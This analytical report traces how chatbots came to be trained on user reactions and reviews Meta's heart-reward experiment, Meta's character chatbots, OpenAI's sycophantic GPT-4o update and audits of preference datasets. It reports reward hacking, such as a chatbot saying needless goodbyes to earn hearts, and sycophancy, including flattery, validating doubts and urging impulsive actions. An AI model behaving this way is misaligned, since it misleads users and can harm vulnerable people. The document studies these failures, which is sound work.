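Joachims, at Cornell University, trained a search engine on pairs of clicked and unclicked items 15 years before the work of Christiano and colleagues. He used clicks because people rarely give explicit feedback, while search logs cost almost nothing. After a couple of hundred training examples, the search engine outperformed Google for the group of users it had learned from. BPR followed seven years after Joachims's work, with a different loss function.

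The early RLHF papers came from another tradition. Christiano and colleagues credit their formula to Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way to estimate scores from paired comparisons, and compare it to the Elo ratings used in chess. The earlier work they discuss is mostly about training robots and other agents from human ratings or preferences, and they cite no papers on clicks or recommender systems.

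Reward-model researchers had their own reasons for using comparisons. People could compare two video clips more consistently than they could score each one. Ziegler and colleagues had similar trouble with ratings from 1 to 10, because good labellers used the scale differently and their standards drifted as the model changed. Recommender researchers had moved away from star ratings partly because most people rate so little. The two fields' different reasons suggest that they adopted pairwise comparisons independently.

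Recommender data played a small part in early RLHF. Ziegler and colleagues used Amazon product reviews, from a dataset published with a paper on recommendations, to train a classifier that could replace human labellers in tests. They later compared a model trained on this classifier's scores with one trained on human comparisons, and people preferred the second model's text 77% of the time. The reviews were opinions about products, so this example doesn't show researchers adopting clicks as a goal.

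*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) has a more direct link to engagement. It is one of two papers that Ziegler and colleagues followed in using the KL penalty. Jaques and colleagues rewarded chatbots for signs that people were enjoying a conversation, including positive sentiment and longer chats, which they described as a signal of engagement. They argued that asking people to press a button after good answers does not scale.

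This is evidence that university researchers could choose engagement as a goal without a product to sell. They chose it for convenience, as recommender researchers often did, but they also drew on the psychology of conversation and earlier work on chatbots. OpenAI's researchers borrowed the penalty, which comes from control theory and works with any reward, but asked labellers to judge the text instead of rewarding conversation length.

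*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) supports this account with a broader history. It traces RLHF to economics, psychology, control theory and philosophical work on utility, going back to a French logic textbook of 1662. It mentions recommender systems only as an earlier case of the dilemma over whether software should serve the preferences people state or the ones their behaviour implies.

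Meta's work on Love reactions is the clearest case of a practice moving from recommenders to language models. Han and colleagues write that the long history of learning from implicit signals in recommendation inspired their approach. They cite YouTube's 2016 recommender and DLRM, the Facebook click model that MLPerf competitors trained on the Criteo log.

This acknowledgement supports the idea that habits carried over, but not that they came from public datasets, since Meta had run its own recommenders for years. Citations are also incomplete evidence of influence, since researchers don't cite everything they have learned from. Christiano and his coauthors may well have known about click models, but their paper doesn't depend on them.

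### How much training still relies on human preferences

The comparison with click models would matter less if developers had stopped using human preferences. Lambert describes RLHF as now just one piece of post-training, the work that turns a model that continues text into a finished assistant. Three published recipes show the change:

| Model | Examples to imitate | Preference data | Checkable rewards |
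|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | About 10,000 | 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning | None |
| Tülu 3, 2024 | About 1 million | About 1 million pairs | About 10,000 prompts |
| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Over 100,000 at first, then about 800,000 | Reward models in the final stage | Main stage of reinforcement learning, and again in the final stage |

A checkable reward depends on something software can verify, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. It is still a proxy, since a program can pass its tests and have serious faults, but it doesn't depend on whether anyone liked the answer. Lambert writes that most innovation in post-training now concerns such rewards and related reasoning methods. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1 used about 147,000 hours of processor time, around 5% of the time used for the underlying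 model's initial training, and the computing used for post-training has grown greatly since.

AI models also do some of the judging that people used to do. For tasks without a single right answer, a model can write a rubric, or list of criteria, for a particular prompt and then grade answers against it. A dataset of "preferences" may therefore contain few or no direct human judgements. Developers often train the grading model on human preferences, so its grades may still reflect them indirectly.

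The companies behind the leading models don't publish their full training details, so outsiders can't calculate how much of a 2026 model's training depends on human preferences. The share of computing spent on preference training would be a poor measure of its influence, because a few comparisons can change a model's behaviour a lot. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, and Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 to change GPT-2's writing style. Lambert associates preference training mainly with style, including the warmth of a model's answers. Users can respond to warmth even when an answer is wrong.

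Preferences matter most where no objective test exists. Nie and colleagues point out that general assistants can learn from such tests, while the goals of social conversation are ambiguous and subjective. For Meta's chatbot characters, they used annotators' preferences as the main reward and treated users' reactions as noisier, secondary evidence.

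## Reports from companies that trained chatbots on user reactions

Companies that run chatbots collect something like a click log, which records when users tap hearts or thumbs, choose between answers, write back or leave. Meta and OpenAI have both trained models on such records and described the results. Meta's two reports include A/B tests, which are the best evidence of what a change in training did. In its post-mortem on a failed update in April 2025, OpenAI explained its mistake but did not publish an experiment. Newspapers have added details from employees, many of them unnamed. These news reports are good evidence of what OpenAI measured and discussed, but weaker evidence of what caused its model's behaviour.

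Both the practice and the worries about it predate these accounts. Chai Research was training chatbots for engagement in 2023. Nie and colleagues list its companion app among several that have attracted millions of users. In 2020, OpenAI's staff argued over whether to let Replika, another companion app, use the company's language model. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the New York Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that staff had foreseen some of the harm (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

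### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues changed only one weight in the training of Meta's chatbot, so their experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of rewarding a user's reaction. They first compared hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down as possible signals. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The figure for thumbs-up was 5%.

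The analysis adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who like a chatbot probably give more hearts and return more often. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that earning more hearts would make users more likely to return. Only about 0.1% of messages get hearts, so a rise of 10 percentage points is also far more than training is likely to achieve.

The researchers then trained a predictor on a million examples, 100,000 of which had received a heart. Its AUC on later conversations was 0.85. Users had mostly given hearts to encouraging messages, friendly goodbyes and factual answers they believed to be correct. The predictor learned to recognize the tone but was poor at telling correct factual answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely give hearts to refusals.

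Training used three reward models. One scored helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and one scored safety, with a weight of 0.3. The third was the heart predictor, with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. This produced three versions of the chatbot, and Meta assigned users to them at random until each version had answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
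| Predictor's average score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in live Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version earned about 1,280 hearts per million messages, compared with 1,000 for the baseline. The 95% confidence interval for its gain is 19% to 37%, and the moderate version's is 1% to 19%. Han and colleagues calculated both as if every prompt were independent. But one user can send many prompts, and some people give hearts much more freely than others, so the true intervals are probably wider, and the moderate version's gain could be due to chance.

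Han and colleagues describe the drops in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Those percentages don't mean much because the scores have an arbitrary zero point, but the difference between two scores is easier to interpret. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a drop of 0.07 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 52% of the time, and a drop of 0.25 means about 56%. The aggressive version was therefore noticeably less helpful but far from useless. These scores come from a model of annotators' judgements, and the live test did not measure whether users found the answers less helpful.

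According to the paper's opening summary, hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The 28% gain came from the aggressive version, but the quoted phrase describes the moderate version better.

### Goodbyes that earn hearts

The aggressive version learned to end conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it wished them well and said goodbye, and it did so again each time they typed more. People often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have received one. This is reward hacking, which means raising a score in ways that don't serve the goal it is meant to measure.

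Han and colleagues found no visible hacking in the moderate version. But in one of their examples, apparently from that version, the chatbot answers a user's greeting by saying how nice it was to chat and wishing them a wonderful day.

The way Han and colleagues combined the rewards may have made the hack easier. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so only the heart predictor scored answers to the prompts used for hearts. On those prompts, a needless goodbye was not penalized for being unhelpful. They suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness, but they left this for later work.

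Goodbyes can explain only a small part of the gain in hearts. Their share of messages rose by about two percentage points, so if each was twice as likely as an average message to earn a heart, they would have increased hearts by about 2%. The rest of the 28% gain must have come from something else, probably the chatbot's more cheerful tone and extra exclamation marks. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Whether the more cheerful tone is an improvement or another hack depends on what users think of it later, which hearts don't measure.

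A company that rewarded time spent would have discouraged this behaviour. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Reactions and time spent are therefore different proxies, and training on one may reduce the other. Han and colleagues did not report how long conversations lasted or how many users returned in the live test, so the size of this trade-off is unknown.

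Before the live test, the researchers had checked whether the predictor's scores matched real behaviour. Across ten earlier models, the correlation between the average score and the change in live Love reactions was 0.95. With only ten models, a 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, which is still strong. Booking.com's correlation was much lower, at −0.1, but the heart predictor had an easier task because its offline score and the live test counted the same thing, as in Amazon's study of product search.

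Meta had not trained any of those ten models to earn hearts, so the correlation doesn't show that the predictor stays accurate once a model is trained to raise its score. The three new versions offer a partial test. The predictor's average score rose by 18% and 33%, while live hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%, so it correctly predicted an increase but overestimated its size. Hearts are still a poor measure of a good answer, and a more accurate predictor would not have fixed that.

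### Fifteen versions of Meta's chatbot characters

Meta's second report describes a much longer effort, openly aimed at increasing engagement. Between January 2024 and April 2025, Nie and colleagues built 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They developed the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and deployed the other eight afterwards.

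They tested each new version against the current one for seven days, usually with about 10% of traffic in each group. "Breadth" was the average share of periods, such as days, in which a person engaged. "Depth" was the average amount of engagement among people who engaged at least once. Depth alone can mislead because it leaves out people who stop engaging. If three people chat for 20, 10 and 3 minutes and the third gives up on the new version, depth rises from 11 minutes to 15 although nobody chats for longer, while breadth falls.

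Seven of the eight deployed versions beat their predecessors on both measures, though not every gain was statistically significant. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. The new versions probably caused these gains, since the tests were randomized, but a week is too short to rule out a novelty effect. Facebook's experiments with quality ratings showed that an effect on activity can reverse after the first months.

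The tests also don't isolate the effect of the training method, since some versions added new features. Letting characters draw pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7% in version 9, and letting them decide when to send a picture helped raise it by another 2.1% in version 10.

The models also improved in ways that users would probably endorse. Characters ignored their instructions in 26.6% of tested replies in version 2 and 5.8% in version 8. In users' conversations, needless refusals fell from over 20% to under 5%. Some of the extra engagement may therefore have come from a better product. Version 7 did worse on a test of difficult mathematics, scoring 50.5% where the Llama model it started from scored 68.0%, though this matters less for a character built for conversation. Nie and colleagues report no survey of whether users were glad they spent the extra time talking to the characters.

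### The failure of version 12

Version 12 barely changed breadth (+0.05%) and reduced depth by 2.9%. Before deployment, developers compare versions by their win rate, the share of prompts for which a reward model prefers the new version's answer to the old one's. Successful versions usually had win rates of 50% to 65%. Version 12 had a win rate of 70.7% on prompts from users' conversations, which looked like the biggest improvement so far, but only 43.7% on prompts from Meta's internal testing.

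Nie and colleagues conclude that training had led the model to produce responses that the reward model could not score reliably. This is Goodhart's law in a production system, and it resembles the invented example in which weakening the penalty led a model to write almost nothing but flattery. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and try to keep win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%.

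The next three versions followed this rule, and engagement rose again. But the evidence for the exact threshold is weak, because it comes from one failure among eight deployments. Meta also made other changes at the same time, including revising its annotator instructions and training data to reduce emoji use, which had jumped in versions 11 and 12. Emojis alone are unlikely to explain the failure, since version 11 also had them and was one of the most successful versions.

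A deployed chatbot can have an odd habit that nobody rewarded. In one experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not directly earn any reward. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

### Why Meta kept user reactions out of reinforcement learning

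Nie and colleagues also trained user-signal models, which are reward models that predict a live user's reaction. They tried predicting hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback and whether the user would send another message within ten minutes. They concluded that these models were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the model favors long answers over useful questions.
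- Many users give a thumbs-up as a conversation ends, when thanks and flattery are common, so the model learns to reward flattery.
- The proportion of positive reactions varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images. A model can therefore predict reactions by recognizing the type of conversation, without judging the answer.
- A user's mood earlier in the conversation affects the reaction, so the model gives too much weight to earlier messages and too little to the latest answer.

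The second problem is also why the other Meta chatbot learned to say goodbye. The third problem resembles a weakness of AUC on ad logs, where a click model can improve its score by learning which websites attract clicks.

Predicting whether a user will send another message creates a different incentive from predicting a thumbs-up. If someone asks which bus goes to the airport, the right answer may earn a thumbs-up and end the conversation, but a partial answer will probably bring another question. In a small study, Nie and colleagues nonetheless found that predictions of both signals agreed well with their main reward model about which versions were better. That model learned from annotators who ranked answers by how engaging they were, so the agreement doesn't show that any of the three measures what is good for users.

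They used these two signals only for rejection sampling, a more limited role. The chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, reward models score them, and developers use the best one as a training example. This limits the damage from a faulty score because the chosen answer must be one the chatbot already writes fairly often. The protection is incomplete because small preferences can add up over many training steps. The chatbot trained on hearts also learned from the best of four answers, but over about 10,000 steps.

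Meta's annotators were also an imprecise guide, because people often disagree about which answer is more engaging. Three people judged the same pairs of answers, and training on their judgements raised a reward model's accuracy from 67% to 71% on pairs where all three agreed. On pairs labelled with one randomly chosen annotator's verdict, accuracy stayed at about 59% to 60%. The advantage of annotators over users' heart reactions is that a company can give annotators better instructions or discard pairs they disagree on.

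### OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update

OpenAI used user reactions in reinforcement learning for an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which it released on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or flatter users when it should have corrected or doubted them. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

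The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

This can happen even when the main reward has no fault. In an invented example, a user shares a bad business plan. An honest critique scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.3 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.7. If the main reward has a weight of 1 and thumbs-up a weight of 0.2, the critique wins by 0.86 to 0.74. If the thumbs-up weight rises to 0.6, the flattering reply wins by 1.02 to 0.98, even though the main reward scores are unchanged.

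OpenAI released the model after its offline evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI says such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. The A/B test therefore partly measured the same reactions that training had rewarded, as often happens with click models.

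Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

The post-mortem doesn't establish how much the thumbs reward contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that each change may have played a part. It did not publish a comparison of the same model trained with and without the thumbs reward, which would show the reward's effect. Meta's experiment makes the explanation more plausible, because increasing only the weight on hearts made its chatbot's tone more cheerful, but Meta did not measure sycophancy.

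### What employees told journalists

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Their account mostly agrees with OpenAI's. It adds that engineers had built many candidate updates, and that the version known internally as HH stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

Earlier in the week of the post-mortem, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That first explanation looks incomplete, because whether users return the next day is already a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, and it also favored the sycophantic model. A test lasting months might have given a different result, as it did for Facebook's clickbait, or it might have favored the sycophantic model again.

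The accounts also differ on what the testers said. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. Either way, people who read the model's answers noticed a problem that had not shown up in the numbers.

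The release also makes it harder to tell what users endorse. People in the A/B test liked HH, but OpenAI's most vocal users hated it and complained within days. Flattery that is pleasant in one answer might become irritating by the twentieth, or the people who complained might differ from the average user. The published evidence can't distinguish between these explanations.

The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't explain crises that developed over weeks or months. OpenAI had replaced it with a version from March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. These cases are a serious warning, but they have no comparison group, and some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users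 would have had a crisis in those months anyway.

*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article from December 2025, described a different user signal. The text also appears in Low (2025), *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and it was collecting millions of these choices a day. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on them with a method staff called "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily with this method barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, though they did far better than expected on a public leaderboard where visitors choose between two models' answers.

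These comparisons avoid some of the problems Nie and colleagues found with thumbs ratings. Both answers follow the same conversation, so the user's earlier mood and the type of request can't explain why one wins. But if people prefer a flattering answer when they see it beside an honest one, training on a cleaner measurement will teach the model to flatter more reliably. One employee told the Journal that the process involved training a model to have users' preferences and then using it to "max out the score".

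According to Schechner and colleagues, the approach led to a large increase in daily active users, which one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. Some staff had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates. The claim about daily users is based on internal dashboards that outsiders can't check. ChatGPT was also growing quickly for other reasons, so this increase is weaker evidence than the A/B test of HH.

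### What OpenAI has changed since

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to change how it approves models. It said it would test for sycophancy before release, block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and add a testing phase for volunteers. In December 2025, it told the Journal that it had also adjusted training so that user feedback would not become too powerful.

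OpenAI's own figures suggest that sycophancy fell between GPT-4o and GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. According to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* ("An era comes to an end"), a Hungarian report from October 2026, OpenAI found sycophantic answers in 14.5% of targeted tests of GPT-4o and in less than 6% for GPT-5. In early measurements of live use, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. OpenAI thus reduced sycophancy without giving up user feedback, though the figures don't show which change in training was responsible.

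Many users found GPT-5 cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in early 2026, a small group of users begged the company to keep it. Fortune (2026) quotes one who wrote that every model can say "I love you" but only GPT-4o "made me feel it". OpenAI said it had taken account of people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot was.

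These users defended the model publicly and on reflection, which is some evidence against the view that people don't endorse what engagement training gives them. Their opinion doesn't settle whether the model was good for them. It is also weak evidence of what the average user thinks, since people who form a strong attachment to a chatbot are the most likely to campaign for it.

By December 2025, OpenAI wanted to use more of this data again. In a memo declaring a "code red" over competition from Google, Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". The Journal reports that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of the approach and could now benefit from it. A spokeswoman said OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. The memo is evidence of what management wanted, but not of how much weight users'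 reactions had in training later models.

In March 2026, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's most-used model that, according to its *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), directly reflects user feedback on things like tone and conversational flow. Later that month, it changed the model again to reduce endings such as "you'll never believe", according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update*. Users had complained that these teasers were a trick to increase engagement. Rewarding continued conversation would encourage such endings, just as rewarding hearts encouraged goodbyes. But a model could also learn them from clickbait in its training text, and the complaints are not evidence of how OpenAI trained it.

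In this case, the company removed an engaging behavior because users complained about it. User feedback can therefore fix a chatbot's faults as well as cause them, and a written complaint is more informative than a thumbs-down because the user explains what was wrong.

### OpenAI's statement that it does not seek attention

Meta describes engagement as the goal of its chatbot characters. By contrast, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) states that the company's goal for ChatGPT isn't to hold people's attention. OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. The company introduced break reminders for long sessions the same day.

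In the same statement, OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are also a form of engagement, so the company's position is that it prefers one engagement measure to others. This is a narrower claim than the statement's opening lines suggest.

The model by Kleinberg and colleagues offers a reasonable case for that preference. In it, a person's reflective self decides whether to come back, so return visits are better evidence of value than session length. But the model assumes that people can foresee what a visit will be worth to them. The Times reports that ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter he had invented a formula that would break the internet. Someone who believes that has a strong reason to return the next day, whether or not the visit will be worth it.

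Return visits appear to have mattered a great deal inside OpenAI. They helped HH win its A/B test. In October 2025, two months after the statement, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that OpenAI was under more competitive pressure than ever and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals, including raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This doesn't contradict the statement, because a company can try to attract more daily users without trying to keep them longer.

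These reports also offer some evidence of where the goal of engagement came from. Turley, who had previously worked at Dropbox and Instacart, told the Times that it was controversial when OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023. Researchers had been judging their work by how impressive the technology was, and they asked why it would matter whether people used it. Engagement seems to have become a measure of success at OpenAI because of product managers and a growing consumer business, despite researchers' doubts. This fits the rival explanation, that commercial incentives are responsible, better than the explanation that machine-learning researchers brought the goal with them from click datasets.

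Employees who change companies can still bring methods for increasing engagement with them. OpenAI hired many people from large technology firms as it grew, and Fidji Simo, a former Meta executive, leads its product efforts. Two of the researchers who wrote Meta's report on chatbot characters now work at OpenAI, and another works at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. These moves alone don't show whether the new employers have adopted such methods.

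## Audits of preference datasets and chatbot leaderboards

Outsiders can inspect public preference datasets, but not the choices that OpenAI and Meta collect from their users. As with the public click logs, anyone can download these datasets, train a model on them and compare results. If the people whose choices they record tend to pick whichever answer pleases them, a model could learn flattery from the data even if no company rewards it for earning hearts or return visits.

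Researchers have examined three such datasets closely. For HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers as if they had written the request themselves. The Chatbot Arena data come from a public website where visitors type their own prompts and vote between two answers, usually from different models. Community Alignment was designed to capture a diversity of values, and its annotators, in five countries, chose among four answers.

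In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic labelled answers in HH-RLHF by their features and used a regression to estimate which features made an answer more likely to be preferred. People tended to prefer answers that matched their beliefs. This doesn't show that the preference was a mistake, since someone who believes that the Earth orbits the Sun should prefer an answer that agrees. The team also found that optimizing the Claude 2 model more strongly against a preference model increased some forms of sycophancy.

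### Separating warranted from inappropriate agreement

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two cases. They did the work at Meta, which trains chatbots on human preferences and so has an interest in the answer. Three of them also helped create Community Alignment, the dataset that came out best.

Their grader, a language model, first labels each claim a user makes as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, based on values or faith, or unverifiable. It then rates the answer from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). An answer counts as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needed correction.

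In one example, a landlord has ignored black mould for six months and a tenant's daughter has fallen ill. The tenant plans to create several accounts to destroy the landlord's ratings. A sycophantic answer approves of the plan. A better one sympathizes with the anger, points out that posting from several accounts means writing fake reviews, and suggests one honest review and a complaint to the housing authorities.

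Three of the researchers labelled 299 answers to check the grader, which agreed with their majority verdict 92% of the time. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged inappropriate agreement where the majority did not. Its results therefore probably overstate how common inappropriate agreement is, though this matters less when comparing two answers to the same prompt.

### What people preferred in the three datasets

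The researchers graded 41,783 instances in which a user made at least one claim. The margin in the table is the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one. Each choice in Community Alignment is among four answers, so it yields several comparisons.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
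| Comparisons | 18,060 | 12,759 | 32,891 |
| Chose the more agreeable answer | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Chose the less agreeable answer | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Answers equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Margin | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Grading with two other language models also gave positive margins in all three datasets, but the graders often disagreed about individual pairs, so the averages are more reliable than any single verdict.

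The preference for inappropriate agreement was weaker. People chose an answer with this fault over one without it more often than the reverse, by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They also disliked answers that challenged a user who was right. In Chatbot Arena, such answers lost about three times in four to answers that didn't do this. Some of the apparent preference for agreement is therefore a reasonable dislike of being wrongly corrected.

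The margins vary a great deal with the kind of claim and with how open the user seems to disagreement:

| Claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
| Valid, from a user who resists disagreement | +19.3% | +21.8% | +8.6% |
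| Invalid, from a user who invites feedback | +6.7% | −3.5% | +4.1% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a small preference for validation that varied between datasets and was often largest where agreement was appropriate. They think these results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. That explanation predicts a broad preference for validation, with the clearest evidence where the user is wrong.

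This is a fair reading of HH-RLHF, but less so of Chatbot Arena, where the margin for invalid moral claims is larger than for valid factual ones. The researchers reported only categories with more than 100 comparisons. Even with 100, the margin of error would be about 14 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain all of a 23-point margin. The preference for agreeable answers in Chatbot Arena also rose from 7.8% when little was at stake to 16.3% when the stakes were high, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5% to 2.9%.

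### Why a weak preference could still matter

The researchers did not train a model on any of the three datasets in this part of the study, so they could not measure what a model would learn from them. They warn that a dataset full of valid claims may teach a model that agreement in general is rewarded, even if the dataset rewards agreement for good reasons.

Training could also magnify a small preference. Suppose a reward model learns from Chatbot Arena that the more agreeable answer wins 59% of the time, and attributes this entirely to agreement. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, agreement is then worth 0.36 points of reward. If a language model starts out equally likely to agree or disagree, and the KL penalty has a weight β of 0.1, the optimal model agrees 97% of the time. This is an extreme case, because real reward models take account of much more than agreement.

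### How instructions may affect the choice

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people had different roles in the three datasets. Chatbot Arena visitors are real users who vote for whichever answer they like, so someone with a bad plan judges answers about their own plan. HH-RLHF crowdworkers only pretend to be the user. Community Alignment annotators may pay more attention to values because of how the task is framed. The measured preference would then depend on who is asked and what they are asked to judge, as well as on the answers.

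The explanation is plausible, but the datasets differ in other ways too. Community Alignment has more conversations about morality and about users' views of themselves. The answers in its pairs were also more often equally agreeable, so there were fewer chances for a preference for agreeable answers to show. To isolate the effect of the instructions, researchers would have to give similar people the same pairs of answers with different instructions.

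The margin in Community Alignment was also low among the English examples (+0.7%), so language doesn't explain it. But American annotators preferred the more agreeable answer by 10.1% when a factual claim was false. This figure is imprecise because it comes from 375 comparisons, many drawn from the same four-way choices. Still, it suggests that a dataset with almost no average preference for agreement can contain a sizeable one when a claim needs correcting.

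The audit recommends more representative annotators and a better balance of claims. Both are changes to the data, and the differences between datasets give some reason to expect them to help.

### Agreement from written rubrics and user profiles

When a language model grades answers in place of people, its instructions can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 desirable values, such as empathy and supportiveness. The prompt didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

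For each value, they trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a rubric that emphasized the value and another with a rubric that favored its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately on 39.88% of test prompts and the second on 36.93%, a gap of 2.95 percentage points. The gap was 0.34 points after ten steps and was still growing at the end of training. The first group agreed inappropriately more often for all 20 values, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

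The models trained with the emphasized rubrics scored only about 2 points higher than a model trained with a neutral rubric. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to make a grader favor sycophancy. With 20 values chosen at random, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meaning rubric can cause sycophancy, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

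Giving the models information about the user had the largest effect, with no further training. The researchers tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to tempt a chatbot into agreeing with a false, distorted or debatable claim. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, from about 22% to 29%. A profile of someone else made little difference. When a long conversation separated the matching profile from the message, the total increase was 2.4 to 3.5 points.

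Every model became more sycophantic with a matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, sycophancy rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Some of these companies had almost eliminated this kind of agreement, whatever their preference data rewarded.

The profiles and messages were synthetic and more revealing than most real conversations, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use. None of the messages made a claim that was simply valid, so this test can't show whether a profile helps a model agree when it should.

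### Disputes over measuring sycophancy

Some measures of sycophancy may penalize politeness. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) studied a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They compared common measures of "social" sycophancy, which count signs such as validation and indirectness, with a measure of receptiveness. Receptive people show that they have considered another person's view, even if they reject it.

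The two measures correlated at 0.64 among answers that told the user they were in the wrong. The researchers then had a language model rewrite human comments to be more receptive without changing the verdict. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the sycophancy scores rose sharply.

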